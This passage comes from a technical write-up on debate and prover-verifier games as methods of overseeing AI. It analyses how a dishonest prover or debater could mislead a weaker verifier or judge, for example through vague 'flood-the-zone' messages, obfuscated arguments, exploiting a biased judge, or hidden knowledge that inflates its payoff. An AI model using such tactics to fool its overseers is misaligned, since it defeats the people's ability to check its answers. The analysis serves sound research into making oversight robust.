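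The Bob-first order gets worse if honest work slightly reduces Alice's payoff. Suppose the reduction is 0.1, while Bob's payoff still depends only on the verdict. If Bob is alert more than 10% of the time, Alice is honest and he earns nothing. If he is alert 9.9% of the time, she does better by always lying, and he wins 9.9% of debates. Bob therefore does best by committing to be alert just under 10% of the time, so that Alice lies. In the other two orders, Alice is still always honest.

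At a checking rate of exactly 10%, Alice is indifferent between lying and being honest, and Bob needs her to choose lying. If he checks slightly less often, she strictly prefers to lie, and he gets nearly the same payoff. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites a theorem of von Stengel and Zamir that in almost all games, leaders can get nearly the same payoff without relying on how followers break ties.

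Bob earns 0 in every Nash equilibrium of this modified game, but almost 0.1 if he commits first. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that such gaps can occur in several classes of games that resemble zero-sum games. In the inspection game described earlier, committing first helped the inspector, who prefers compliance, deter cheating. Bob has no reason to deter lies, because he earns only from the ones he catches.

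### What a commitment requires

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses the following game to illustrate the advantage of committing. One player chooses the row and the other chooses the column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player earns 1 more from Up than from Down, whichever column the other player chooses. If both choose at once, the row player chooses Up, the column player, expecting this, chooses Left, and the row player earns 1. If the row player can commit to Down first, the column player chooses Right and the row player earns 2. The row player does better still by committing to play Down with probability 51% and Up with probability 49%, because Right remains the column player's best reply and the row player earns $0.49\times3+0.51\times2=2.49$.

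Merely announcing Down wouldn't work, because the row player would gain by switching to Up at the last moment. Conitzer explains that the leader must be unable to go back on the commitment, and that the follower must see it before acting. The follower sees the probability of each move, but not which move the leader ends up making.

Freezing a model's weights meets the first requirement. The other model doesn't need to read those weights, because it can learn how the frozen model behaves by playing against it many times. A Bob trained against a frozen Alice can learn how often she lies and on which kinds of question, but in any particular debate he still has to decide whether to search without knowing if she is lying. He also learns only the parts of her strategy that come up in his training, whereas a follower in the theory responds optimally to all of it.

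### The losses in a prover-verifier game

In the game of Anil and colleagues, the prover receives a question $x$ and sends a message $z$. The verifier then assigns a probability $p_v$ to each answer. Let $y$ be the correct answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The verifier and the prover try to minimise the losses

$$\mathcal L_v=\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 p_v(y\mid x,z)\big],\qquad \mathcal L_p=\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 p_v(1\mid x,z)\big].$$

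The verifier's loss is 0 if it gives the correct answer a probability of 1. It is 1 if that probability is one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The prover's loss is calculated the same way, but from the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct.

Anil and colleagues consider three orders in which the players can commit to their weights: prover first, verifier first, or both at once. The question and its correct answer can arrive before or after these choices, or between them if the players choose in turn, which makes eight games. In all eight, the verifier reads the prover's message before answering, whichever player commits first.

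For each game, Anil and colleagues ask whether equilibrium is "necessary" and whether it is "sufficient" for a complete and sound protocol. It is necessary if every such protocol is an equilibrium, and sufficient if every equilibrium is such a protocol.

| Order of events | Necessary | Sufficient | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | yes | yes | none |
| Verifier, question, prover | yes | yes | none |
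| Both at once, question | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, question | no | no | flood-the-zone |
| Prover, question, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Question, both at once | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Question, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Question, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |

### How the other six games fail

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier chooses its weights after the question arrives, because it can choose weights that output the correct answer to that question whatever the prover sends. Its loss is 0, but it can't check anything. A verifier that memorises the answers to its training questions fails in much the same way, which is a practical reason to test it on new questions.

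The coordination problem arises when the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously. They can end up in a Nash equilibrium where the prover sends uninformative messages and the verifier ignores them. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, because the verifier would ignore even a good proof, and reading the messages would tell it nothing. The verifier would do better in another equilibrium, but both players would have to start using a proof system together.

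Flood-the-zone occurs when the prover commits first and foresees how the verifier will adapt. Suppose the answer to half of all questions is yes, and the prover can either prove a true yes or send a blank message.

1. If the prover always sends a blank, the verifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half. The prover's loss is 1.
2. If the prover starts to prove half of the true yeses, and the verifier accepts the proofs but treats blanks as before, the prover's average loss falls to 0.75.
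3. Once the verifier adapts, it learns that only a third of blanks now go with a yes. The prover's loss rises to 1.19.
4. If the prover proves every true yes, a blank always means no. The verifier gives yes a probability of 0 on those questions, and the prover's loss is infinite.

A prover that takes the verifier's current behaviour as given would move from step 1 to step 2, but one that commits first looks ahead to steps 3 and 4, so it sends only blanks. Anil and colleagues named this failure after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much misleading material that people can no longer tell what is true.

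Changing the prover's loss wouldn't make prover-first games safe, even though sending no information is best for the prover only because of the logarithm in that loss. Suppose the prover wants as many yes verdicts as possible, the verifier wants to be right as often as possible, and the correct answer is yes for 30% of questions. If the prover sends full proofs, it gets a yes on 30% of questions. It does better if it sends the same vague message, such as "trust me", for every question whose answer is yes and for slightly fewer than 3/7 of the others. The correct answer is then yes for just over half of the questions with this message, so the verifier does best to answer yes whenever it sees it, and the prover gets a yes on almost 60% of questions. The verifier is wrong on almost 30% of questions, about as many as if it had ignored the prover and always answered no.

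If the verifier commits first, it can announce that it will reject every claim that comes without a proof. The prover then does best by giving a proof whenever the correct answer is yes.

### Why verifier-first equilibria are complete and sound

The theorem for verifier-first games assumes that at least one deterministic verifier strategy, $v^*$, is both complete and sound. With a suitable prover, $v^*$ answers every question correctly, and no prover can make it accept a false yes. Under this assumption, every equilibrium must also be complete and sound.

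1. If the verifier commits to $v^*$, the prover's best reply is to send convincing proofs when the answer is yes. It can't fool $v^*$ when the answer is no, so the verifier's loss is 0.
2. If the verifier commits to a strategy that isn't sound, some message makes it give a positive probability to yes on a question whose answer is no. The prover finds such a message, and the verifier's loss is above 0.
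3. If the strategy isn't complete, there is some true yes that no message can fully convince the verifier of, so its loss is again above 0.
4. A leader chooses the strategy with the lowest loss after the follower's reply, which rules out the strategies in steps 2 and 3.

Conversely, a complete and sound prover-verifier pair is always an equilibrium. The verifier already has the lowest possible loss, and the prover convinces it whenever the correct answer is yes and can't convince it when the answer is no.

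Step 1 has a technical gap. Because $v^*$ gives yes a probability of 0 whenever the answer is no, the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it does, so it has no incentive to send good proofs even when the answer is yes. The argument works if the prover chooses the best message for each question separately, as it does when it chooses after the question arrives. It also works if the verifier always gives both answers at least a small probability, as Anil and colleagues assume in their analysis of training.

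When both players choose at once, the converse still holds, so a complete and sound pair is a Nash equilibrium. Steps 1 to 4 don't apply, because the verifier can't count on the prover changing its messages in response. An equilibrium in which the verifier ignores everything therefore remains possible.

When the prover commits first, the game can have an equilibrium that isn't a good protocol. Anil and colleagues show this with a problem that has two equally common questions, in which the prover must choose between messages that reveal the answer and messages that are the same for both questions. The prover does better with the uninformative messages, so the good protocol isn't an equilibrium.

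Every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so Anil and colleagues train both models towards a Nash equilibrium and then test whether the verifier would still do well if it committed first. They freeze the verifier and either continue training the prover or search directly for the most convincing message on each question. The first attack corresponds to the verifier-first game in which the prover commits before the question arrives, and the second to the game in which it commits afterwards. A verifier that withstands both attacks might still accept a false proof that neither found.

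### Verifiers that sometimes make mistakes

Hammond and Adam-Day point out that assuming the verifier is never fooled greatly limits the theorem. Only problems in NP have such a verifier, and deterministic verifiers are also limited to NP. Interactive proofs can handle problems beyond NP, up to PSPACE, because the verifier chooses questions at random and accepts a small chance of being fooled.

With such verifiers, the equivalence fails in both directions. Hammond and Adam-Day give an example in which a randomising verifier accepts every true yes and accepts a false one with probability at most 5/8. The two error probabilities add to less than 1, so the protocol counts as valid. With one prover, the verifier accepts false yeses only 3/8 of the time. This prover and verifier aren't in equilibrium, because the prover can raise its success rate to 5/8 on one of the two false questions by sending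 a different message. Failure in this direction is fairly harmless, since the protocol remains valid after the prover switches.

The other direction matters more, because an equilibrium may not be valid. The verifier minimises its average loss, while completeness and soundness must hold for every question. Suppose one verifier errs 10% of the time on every question, and another is perfect on 99% of questions but tosses a coin on the rest. The second has an average error rate of only 0.5%, so minimising average loss favours it. But if the rare questions include some whose correct answer is yes and some whose correct answer is no, its worst error probabilities are one half for each kind. These add up to 1, so the second verifier isn't valid. In an application such as code review, the rare questions could include the most serious security flaws.

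Hammond and Adam-Day therefore propose a game in which the prover and verifier exchange several messages and the losses depend on the hardest questions. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the verifier's highest probability of rejecting any true yes, and $\epsilon_s$ its highest probability of accepting any false one, against the prover it faces. The losses are

$$\mathcal L_v=\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s,\qquad \mathcal L_p=\epsilon_c-\epsilon_s.$$

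The extra messages let the verifier ask questions. For example, to decide whether two networks of points are identical apart from their labels, the verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. It can't do this if the prover sends a single message and the verifier can only accept or reject.

Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if a valid protocol exists, a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium of this game. The approximation is loose. If the best available protocol has errors that add up to 0.1, the prover's strategy qualifies when its loss is within 0.9 of the lowest it could achieve, on a scale from −1 to 1. The verifier's tolerance also allows any total error below 1. The theorem therefore comes close to restating the definition of a valid protocol in game-theoretic terms, and training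 still has to find a good one.

A valid protocol can also be unreliable in a single run. If both error rates are 45%, getting them below 0.1% takes a majority vote over about a thousand independent runs.

Measuring the worst case is harder. A developer has a limited number of labelled questions, and the one the verifier handles worst may not be among them. As one remedy, Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third player, an adversary that searches for two questions on which the verifier is most likely to err, one whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no. They prove that this player doesn't change the equilibria for the prover and verifier, but the adversary must be able to produce any question, and the developer must know the correct answers to the questions the adversary picks.

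### When the prover also chooses the answer

The prover in these games always argues that the answer is yes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, the prover instead writes solutions to mathematics problems. It is randomly assigned either a helpful role, in which it should write a correct solution, or a sneaky role, in which it should write an incorrect one. Any solution that fits the role gets a higher reward than any that doesn't, and among those that fit, more convincing solutions get higher rewards. The verifier gets a higher reward the better it distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones.

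The accompanying theorem is again an equivalence between verifier-first equilibria and complete, sound protocols. It allows many losses and rewards, so it doesn't depend on the logarithm that Anil and colleagues use. But it relies on a strong assumption, that the prover can play every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. In the proof, if the verifier would accept some incorrect solution, the sneaky prover switches to that solution on one problem and leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged. A language model may be unable to make so precise a change, since an update that improves its answer to one problem usually affects others. The model may settle into a strategy that never uses a flaw in the verifier, which leaves the verifier with no incentive to fix it. The paper acknowledges that language models don't match the theorem's assumptions exactly.

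Completeness in this theorem also requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly. No model does this when the problems are hard, so the theorem doesn't apply, even if the verifier is perfectly sound. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* removes this requirement by having a translator rewrite a fixed solver's solution. The translator is *faithful* if it keeps the solver's answer. Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the translation when that answer is correct.

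In the verifier-first equilibria of this decoupled game, the translator is always faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator still argues as convincingly as it can for the wrong answer, and the verifier rejects it. The theorem can therefore cover a system whose solver makes mistakes, provided the verifier catches all of them.

| Game | Prover's task | Errors the theorem allows | Main assumption |
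|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Argue for yes in one message | None | Some deterministic verifier is complete and sound |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | Argue for yes over several messages | Error probabilities that add up to less than 1 | A valid protocol exists, and losses depend on the worst case |
| *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* | Solve the problem and write a solution | None | The verifier can reach zero loss, and the prover can change any one solution separately |
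| *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* | Rewrite a fixed solver's solution | Wrong answers from the solver, but none from the verifier | As in the row above, for the translator |

All four theorems assume that the available strategies include an adequate verifier. In the decoupled game, the proof uses a perfect classifier, which scores every correct solution 1 and every incorrect one 0. If correctness means having the right final answer, a perfect classifier has to recognise the right answer to every problem, however badly the solution explains it. This is a demanding requirement for a model chosen for being weaker than the prover.

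A less capable verifier can be enough. It may reject correct solutions that it can't follow, as long as it accepts at least one correct solution to each problem and no incorrect ones. The helpful prover then learns to write the kind of solutions the verifier accepts. But whether a small neural network can do even this has to be tested for each set of problems. If it can't, the prover may still sometimes fool the verifier at equilibrium.

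### Why the verifier leads here and Alice leads in some debates

In a prover-verifier game, the verifier gets the highest reward for being right, so its incentives match the developer's. When the verifier commits first, it chooses a way of checking that accounts for the prover exploiting any weakness. When the prover commits first, it chooses its messages based on how the verifier will respond, and the verifier can only respond as well as possible to the messages it gets.

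In debate, the developer fixes the judge's rules before training either side, so the judge has in effect already committed. That leaves the order between Alice and Bob, who both want only to win. If Alice commits first, Bob adapts to any habit of lying she commits to and exposes her lies because that helps him win. She can't gain by being vague, as a prover who commits first can, because Bob's adaptation doesn't change how the judge interprets her messages.

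If Bob leads, his own payoff gives him no reason to choose a strategy that keeps Alice honest, as the checking game shows. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing Bob's strategy directly, for example by having ordinary software pick subclaims at random. This is harder when Bob needs skills that only training can provide.

The proof method can also determine who commits first. In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice must commit first because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers.

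## Prover-estimator debate and its leader-follower guarantee

In the original recursive debate, Bob must identify the false subclaim, which may be infeasible if Alice's argument is obfuscated. In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue, and she gains by showing that his probability for it was wrong. If neither can locate the flaw, Bob can spread his doubt over all the subclaims, and Alice can't show that any of his probabilities is unreasonable.

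In code review, for example, Bob may be unable to find a bug but still doubt that any single test proves much. Alice then needs enough good tests to make her case convincing despite his doubts.

### The protocol

Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for combining subclaims into a verdict, a depth $d$, and a number $\rho$ that sets how fast the rewards grow. Alice starts the debate by answering the question yes or no. Bob gives his probability that the right answer is yes, and trusted software draws yes with that probability and no otherwise. Alice receives $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ if the draw matches her answer.

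The rounds then count down from $k=d$ to $k=1$. Each round has a current claim, initially the question itself, and Bob has already given it a probability $p$.

1. Alice says whether $p$ is too low, too high or about right. Her choice sets $s$ to 1, −1 or 0.
2. She splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for all the combinations of true and false subclaims. These also determine his probability for each subclaim.
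4. The software draws one combination with those probabilities and applies the agreed rule. The result $M$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
5. Alice receives $\rho^{-k}\,s\,(M-p)$.
6. She picks one subclaim to be the next claim, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new $p$.

In the last round, $k=0$, the judge decides the remaining claim, and Alice receives $s(M-p)$, where $M$ is the judge's verdict. A fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for this claim, so she can't tailor it to the debate. Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's total.

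The average of $M$ in step 4 is the probability of the claim that Bob's new estimates imply. So Alice gains in step 5 if his new estimates contradict his old estimate in the direction she predicted. With $\rho=2$ and $d=3$, her first answer earns 1/16 if it matches the draw. The rewards are then scaled by 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 in the three rounds of splitting, and by 1 in the round the judge settles.

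Suppose Alice makes a false claim that depends on ten subclaims all being true, and exactly one of them is false, but nobody can tell which. Bob considers each equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too high, she gains 0.9 one time in ten and loses 0.1 the other nine times, before scaling, so her average gain is zero. In the original protocol, Bob would have lost nine out of ten such debates.

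### Stability and the correction of July 2026

Bob can try the same trick against a correct argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but he gives the main claim a probability of 0 and again says that one unknown subclaim is false, which gives each subclaim a probability of 90%. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in that round. She can then pick any subclaim and say that 90% is too low, but his error has shrunk from 1 to 0.1. Unless the next round's rewards are ten times larger, he escapes most of the penalty.

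Stability limits how much he can gain this way. An argument is $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $e$ in each of Bob's subclaim probabilities lead to an error of at most $\rho e$ in the probability they imply for the main claim. If all ten subclaims have to be true, $\rho$ is 10. If only a majority of many subclaims has to be true, and two thirds of them are, $\rho$ is about 4.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, got this definition wrong. It measured Bob's errors using *conditional* probabilities, meaning his probability for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses *marginal* probabilities, meaning his overall probability for each subclaim.

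The difference matters because Bob can correlate his errors. Suppose a claim needs two of three subclaims to be true, and all three are true. If Bob gives each subclaim an independent 10% chance of being false, his estimates imply a 2.8% chance that the claim is false. But he could give each of the three pairs a 5% chance of being false together, with the remaining subclaim true. Each subclaim still has a 10% chance of being false, but the claim now has a 15% chance. The old definition didn't cover this case because Bob's conditional probabilities are far off. If the first subclaim is false, he gives the second a 50% chance of being false too. Under the new definition he is within 10% of the truth on every subclaim, and the argument has a $\rho$ of 1.5.

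The earlier theorem assumed $\rho=\tfrac12$, so errors had to shrink as they passed from subclaims to the claim. With marginal probabilities, $\rho$ can't be below 1 for any argument whose outcome depends on its subclaims, because Bob can always put a small probability on enough of them being false at once. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) had proposed making arguments stable by voting over many independent pieces of evidence. Voting can still lower $\rho$, but not below 1, because Bob doesn't have to treat the evidence as independent.

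The corrected protocol therefore lets errors grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level and makes the rewards grow just as fast. Beth Barnes, who had first described obfuscated arguments, pointed out in a comment on the 2025 post that the old condition ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The new condition allows such a proof, but the reward for honesty is then small. A proof with 1,024 necessary steps, halved ten times, has $\rho=2$ and $d=10$, so Alice's first answer is worth 1/2048. If each claim instead needs two of three subclaims, and all of them are true, ten levels lead to 59,049 final claims, but her first answer is worth more, about 1/87.

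### What an honest Alice can secure

The main theorem has two halves, with the quantifiers in opposite orders:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{completeness:}\quad & \exists A\;\forall B\quad \mathbb E\big[V^{A,B}(x)\big]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}\quad\text{for almost all questions } x,\\[4pt]
\text{soundness:}\quad & \forall A\;\exists B\quad \mathop{\mathbb E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[V^{A,B}(x)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\Pr[A\text{ answers correctly}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta .
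\end{aligned}$$

Here $V^{A,B}(x)$ is Alice's payoff on question $x$, and $\eta$ is an error term that can be made as small as desired by allowing a large enough Bob. Completeness holds against every Bob, however large, if honest Alice can split almost every question into stable subclaims and answer all of them correctly. Soundness requires neither condition, so it still applies if a lying Alice uses unstable or unanswerable subclaims.

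The proof of completeness is short. Let $e_k$ be the error in Bob's probability at the start of round $k$. Honest Alice always names the right direction and picks the subclaim on which he is furthest from the truth. By stability, his new estimates imply a probability for the current claim that is off by at most $\rho\,e_{k-1}$. Her average reward in round $k$ is therefore at least

$$\rho^{-k}\,(e_k-\rho\,e_{k-1})\;=\;\rho^{-k}e_k-\rho^{-(k-1)}e_{k-1}.$$

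When we add up the rounds, each subtracted term cancels against the next round's first term. The last one cancels against the $e_0$ that she receives when the judge settles the final claim. Only $\rho^{-d}e_d$ is left, where $e_d$ is Bob's error on the original question. Her first answer earns $\rho^{-(d+1)}(1-e_d)$ on average, so in total she gets at least

$$\rho^{-(d+1)}+\big(\rho^{-d}-\rho^{-(d+1)}\big)\,e_d .$$

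The second term is never negative, so an honest Alice gets at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$. Bob can keep her to that minimum only by giving the right probability at the start. With $\rho=2$ and $d=3$, she gets at least 1/16, or at least 1/8 if Bob denies a correct answer outright.

### Probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth

For soundness, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't exploit, even when he can't work out which subclaims are true. The proof adapts a concept from *Outcome Indistinguishability (2020)*, which studies predictors that assign probabilities to uncertain events. The concept compares two lists of the same questions, one with answers from the real world and the other with answers generated from the predictor's probabilities. The predictor is indistinguishable from the truth if no test in some agreed class can tell the two lists apart by more than a small margin $\delta$.

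Whether a set of probabilities passes depends on the tests. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day passes every test that ignores the weather, but fails one that takes dark clouds into account. In the debate, the tests are those that someone could carry out by running Alice a few times. If she can pick out the false subclaim among the ten, a test can use her choice, and Bob's probabilities have to reflect it. Otherwise, Bob can pass by assigning 90% to every subclaim.

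Alice's rewards are tests of this kind. In each round, replacing the answers drawn from Bob's probabilities with the true ones changes her average reward by less than $\delta$. With the true answers, the reward she can earn depends on how well she spotted an error in Bob's previous estimate, which is worth less than another $\delta$. She therefore earns less than $2\delta$ per round on average. Her first answer matches Bob's draw about as often as it matches the truth, so a wrong first answer also earns her almost nothing.

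This argument holds only if Bob has access to whatever Alice knows. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, explained in the comments on the 2025 post that the two debaters should be the same or similar models, and that Bob should perhaps also see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to use arguments that he can't defend against.

Soundness also depends on the judge. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, described a judge who always finds claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice could steer the debate so that Bob must either disagree with the judge at the end or contradict his own earlier estimates, and she would benefit either way. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem that can make the result unsafe even if the judge evaluates every branch of the argument without a debate.

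### A Bob that nobody can build

The proof describes a procedure that would produce a suitable Bob, which shows that one exists. With Alice's strategy fixed, the procedure works as follows in each round of the debate.

1. Start with a Bob who gives every combination of true and false the same probability.
2. Look for a test, based on running Alice, that distinguishes answers drawn from his probabilities from the true answers.
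3. If there is one, shift his probabilities slightly to weaken that test.
4. Repeat until no test works.

This is a form of gradient descent, and a standard theorem limits how many shifts it needs. The finished Bob is a circuit that applies the shifts in order, running Alice where a shift depends on her behaviour. He doesn't need the true answers to debate.

Step 2, however, does need the true answers to all the subclaims, and computing them may take exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the procedure "cannot be run". A developer who had those answers would have little need for a debate. The proof limits Bob's size but provides no feasible way to find him, whereas the proof for doubly-efficient debate spells out what an honest Bob does.

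The limit is also large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, because the bound grows only polynomially with the length of the question. For a question of $n$ bits, it is proportional to

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}.$$

With three subclaims per round, a question of 1,000 bits, $d=3$ and $\eta=0.00125$, the bound comes to about nine trillion gates, leaving out the constant factor, and each gate may run Alice. The bound is exponential in the number of subclaims because Bob must track every combination of answers. A much smaller Bob may be good enough, but the theorem doesn't show that one exists. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, suggested in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the existence of such circuits may be too weak a result to matter in practice.

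### From the two halves to an equilibrium

In an *approximate* Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader, her strategy and Bob's reply may each earn up to $\alpha$ less than the best available. Honesty secures a payoff of $v = \rho^{-(d+1)}$. Let $\gamma$ be the share of questions that Alice answers wrongly in such an equilibrium.

1. By soundness, some Bob would hold her to $(1-\gamma)v+\eta$.
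2. The actual Bob does at most $\alpha$ worse than that, so she earns at most $(1-\gamma)v+\eta+\alpha$.
3. By completeness, she could earn at least $(1-2\epsilon)v$ by switching to the honest strategy, even after Bob adapts to it. The $2\epsilon$ allows for a few questions on which she can't find a stable argument or can't answer all the subclaims.
4. She falls short of her best option by at most $\alpha$, so $(1-2\epsilon)v\le(1-\gamma)v+\eta+2\alpha$.

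Rearranging gives

$$\gamma\;\le\;2\epsilon+\frac{\eta+2\alpha}{v}.$$

The theorem sets $\eta=\epsilon v$ and requires $\alpha<\epsilon v$, so Alice is wrong on fewer than $5\epsilon$ of the questions.

With $\rho=2$, $d=3$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, honesty secures $v=1/16=0.0625$, and both players have to be within $0.02/16=0.00125$ of their best. The bound on wrong answers is $0.04+0.02+0.04=0.10$, so Alice is right on more than 90% of questions.

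This standard is hard for training to meet, because the payoff in a single debate can be hundreds of times larger than 0.00125. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5, measuring their average with a standard error of 0.00125 takes 160,000 debates. The standard becomes stricter with more depth or less stability. With $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, honesty secures 1/4096, and the tolerance falls to about five millionths.

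The 90% is also an average over the questions used in training, so the errors could be concentrated on one kind of question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only that the payoffs favour correct answers on average, not that the judge can tell who is right in any particular debate.

### Can a developer read success off Alice's payoff?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer can tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff. If honest, stable arguments are available and she has learned to use them, she earns about $v$. If she is often wrong, Bob can push her payoff below a known threshold.

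He may not do so, even though he can. The following table gives Alice's average payoff with $\rho=2$ and $d=3$, assuming she correctly names the direction of Bob's first error and all his later estimates are right.

| Alice's answers | Bob's first probability for the right answer | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0.0625 |
| Always wrong | 100% | 0 |
| Always wrong | 67% | 0.0625 |
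| Always right | 50% | 0.094 |
| Always wrong | 50% | 0.094 |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0.1875 |

In the third row, Alice gets every question wrong but earns exactly as much as an honest Alice against a perfect Bob. The draw from Bob's first probability matches her wrong answer a third of the time, which earns her about 0.021. She then earns about 0.042 by exposing the error in that probability. In the last row, she persuades Bob of a falsehood and then profits because he believed it.

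So a payoff near 0.0625 is good evidence of honesty only if Bob is close to his best reply. A Bob within 0.00125 of his best reply would hold any Alice to at most 0.065, so a long-run average of 0.094 means that Bob is further than that from his best reply. Honesty secures about 0.06 against every Bob, so if Alice earns clearly less, either she isn't playing the honest strategy or the questions don't have the stable, answerable arguments that the theorem requires.

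A developer could check whether Bob was close to his best reply by freezing Alice and continuing to train him. If her payoff drops, he wasn't. If it doesn't, he might have been, or training might be unable to find the better Bob that the theorem proves exists.

### Could one Bob work against every Alice?

One Bob is enough for the first estimate of the debate, because the questions come from a fixed distribution that Alice can't influence. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited (2015)* sketches how the minimax theorem can then provide a single predictor that passes many tests at once. *Supersimulators (2025)* restates a result that a single predictor of size proportional to $s/\varepsilon^2$ can pass every test of size up to $s$ with a margin of $\varepsilon$. For a margin of 1%, the predictor is 10,000 times the size of the largest tests, up to a constant factor.

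In later rounds, Alice writes the subclaims that Bob has to assess, so each Alice gives him a different distribution of subclaims. Bob could prepare for a known list of Alices, but the bound on his size grows quickly with the length of the list. If each of a hundred Alices accounts for 1% of his debates, his average error has to be a hundred times smaller to guarantee the same protection against each of them, which raises the bound by a factor of 10,000.

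There is probably no such Bob who works against every Alice of a given size. Suppose each possible Alice has memorised the prime factors of a different large number. Let $D$ be a fact about her number's factors that nobody can guess better than chance without knowing the factors. If the rules permit it, she can split any claim $C$ into "$C$ and $D$" and "$C$ and not $D$". When $C$ is true, exactly one of these is true, and she knows which. A Bob built for this Alice can learn the answer by running her, but a Bob who has to face every Alice would need to store the factors of an astronomical number of integers or be able to factor any of them, so he can only give each subclaim a probability of 50%.

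With $\rho=2$ and $d=3$, Alice can answer a question wrongly, earn nothing in the first round, and then use this split. She picks the true subclaim and says that 50% is too low. If she can defend it with stable arguments, the completeness calculation gives her at least $\tfrac14\times\tfrac12=\tfrac18$, twice what honesty secures. Randomising doesn't help Bob here, just as it doesn't help him against the Alices who hide secret 30-digit numbers.

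This lets Alice's payoff exceed the ceiling, but it doesn't necessarily make lying worthwhile. The later rewards don't depend on her first answer, so if Bob's first estimate is right, she would earn another 1/16 by answering correctly and then using the same trick. An Alice with such secrets is therefore still rewarded for a correct answer, but her total payoff is weak evidence of whether she gave one. Bob's first estimates will stay good only if training keeps rewarding them despite the noise that the later rounds add.

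### Updating Bob more often than Alice

In the theorem, Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so it has to change when hers does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice, so that she learns from debates against a Bob who is close to a best reply to her current strategy. With equal numbers of updates, she might learn from a weakness that he was about to correct.

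They also recommend giving the debaters different jobs, with Alice proposing and defending a solution while Bob looks for flaws and judges how plausible her evidence is. Bob's probabilities could come from asking a language model the same question many times, or from the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false".

The theorem doesn't specify how many updates Bob needs. More updates bring him closer to the best Bob that training can produce, but that Bob may be much worse than the one in the proof. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports updating small models in a ratio of five to one, with no reliable improvement in either.

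## Sensitivity-based debate and its guarantee against any opponent

In prover-estimator debate, a good Bob has to adapt to each Alice. Li and colleagues designed a protocol for the same class of stable arguments in which a single, simple Bob works against every Alice. He works out how much Alice's conclusion depends on each subclaim, without estimating whether the subclaim is true. He then picks a subclaim at random, favouring those the conclusion depends on most.

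### The protocol

Everyone agrees beforehand on a depth $d$, a limit $\rho$ on sensitivity, and a rule for combining subclaims. Alice answers the question yes or no. The following steps then repeat $d$ times, with the question as the first claim.

1. Alice splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims and answers each one yes or no. Her answers must combine to give the answer she has already given for the current claim, or she loses.
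2. Bob calculates how sensitive the combined result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above $\rho$, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. It becomes the current claim.

After the last draw, the judge answers the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her, and Bob wins if not.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers in a field support some statistical assumption, and lists 66 as supporting it. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed, so if Bob picks one of them at random, he finds a false subclaim at least 26% of the time. If she lists only 50, a single error could overturn the majority, and a random pick might find it only 2% of the time. With $\rho=4$, Bob rejects the list of 50 as too sensitive.

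Because the calculation uses Alice's own answers, she can pass the sensitivity check by exaggerating, for example by listing 66 papers when only 49 support the claim. But the more she exaggerates, the more false subclaims there are for Bob to find.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Let $z$ be Alice's list of answers and $f(z)$ the result of combining them. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers changes the result. The *fractional block sensitivity* of $f$ at $z$ is the solution to either of two linear programs, which have the same optimum by duality:

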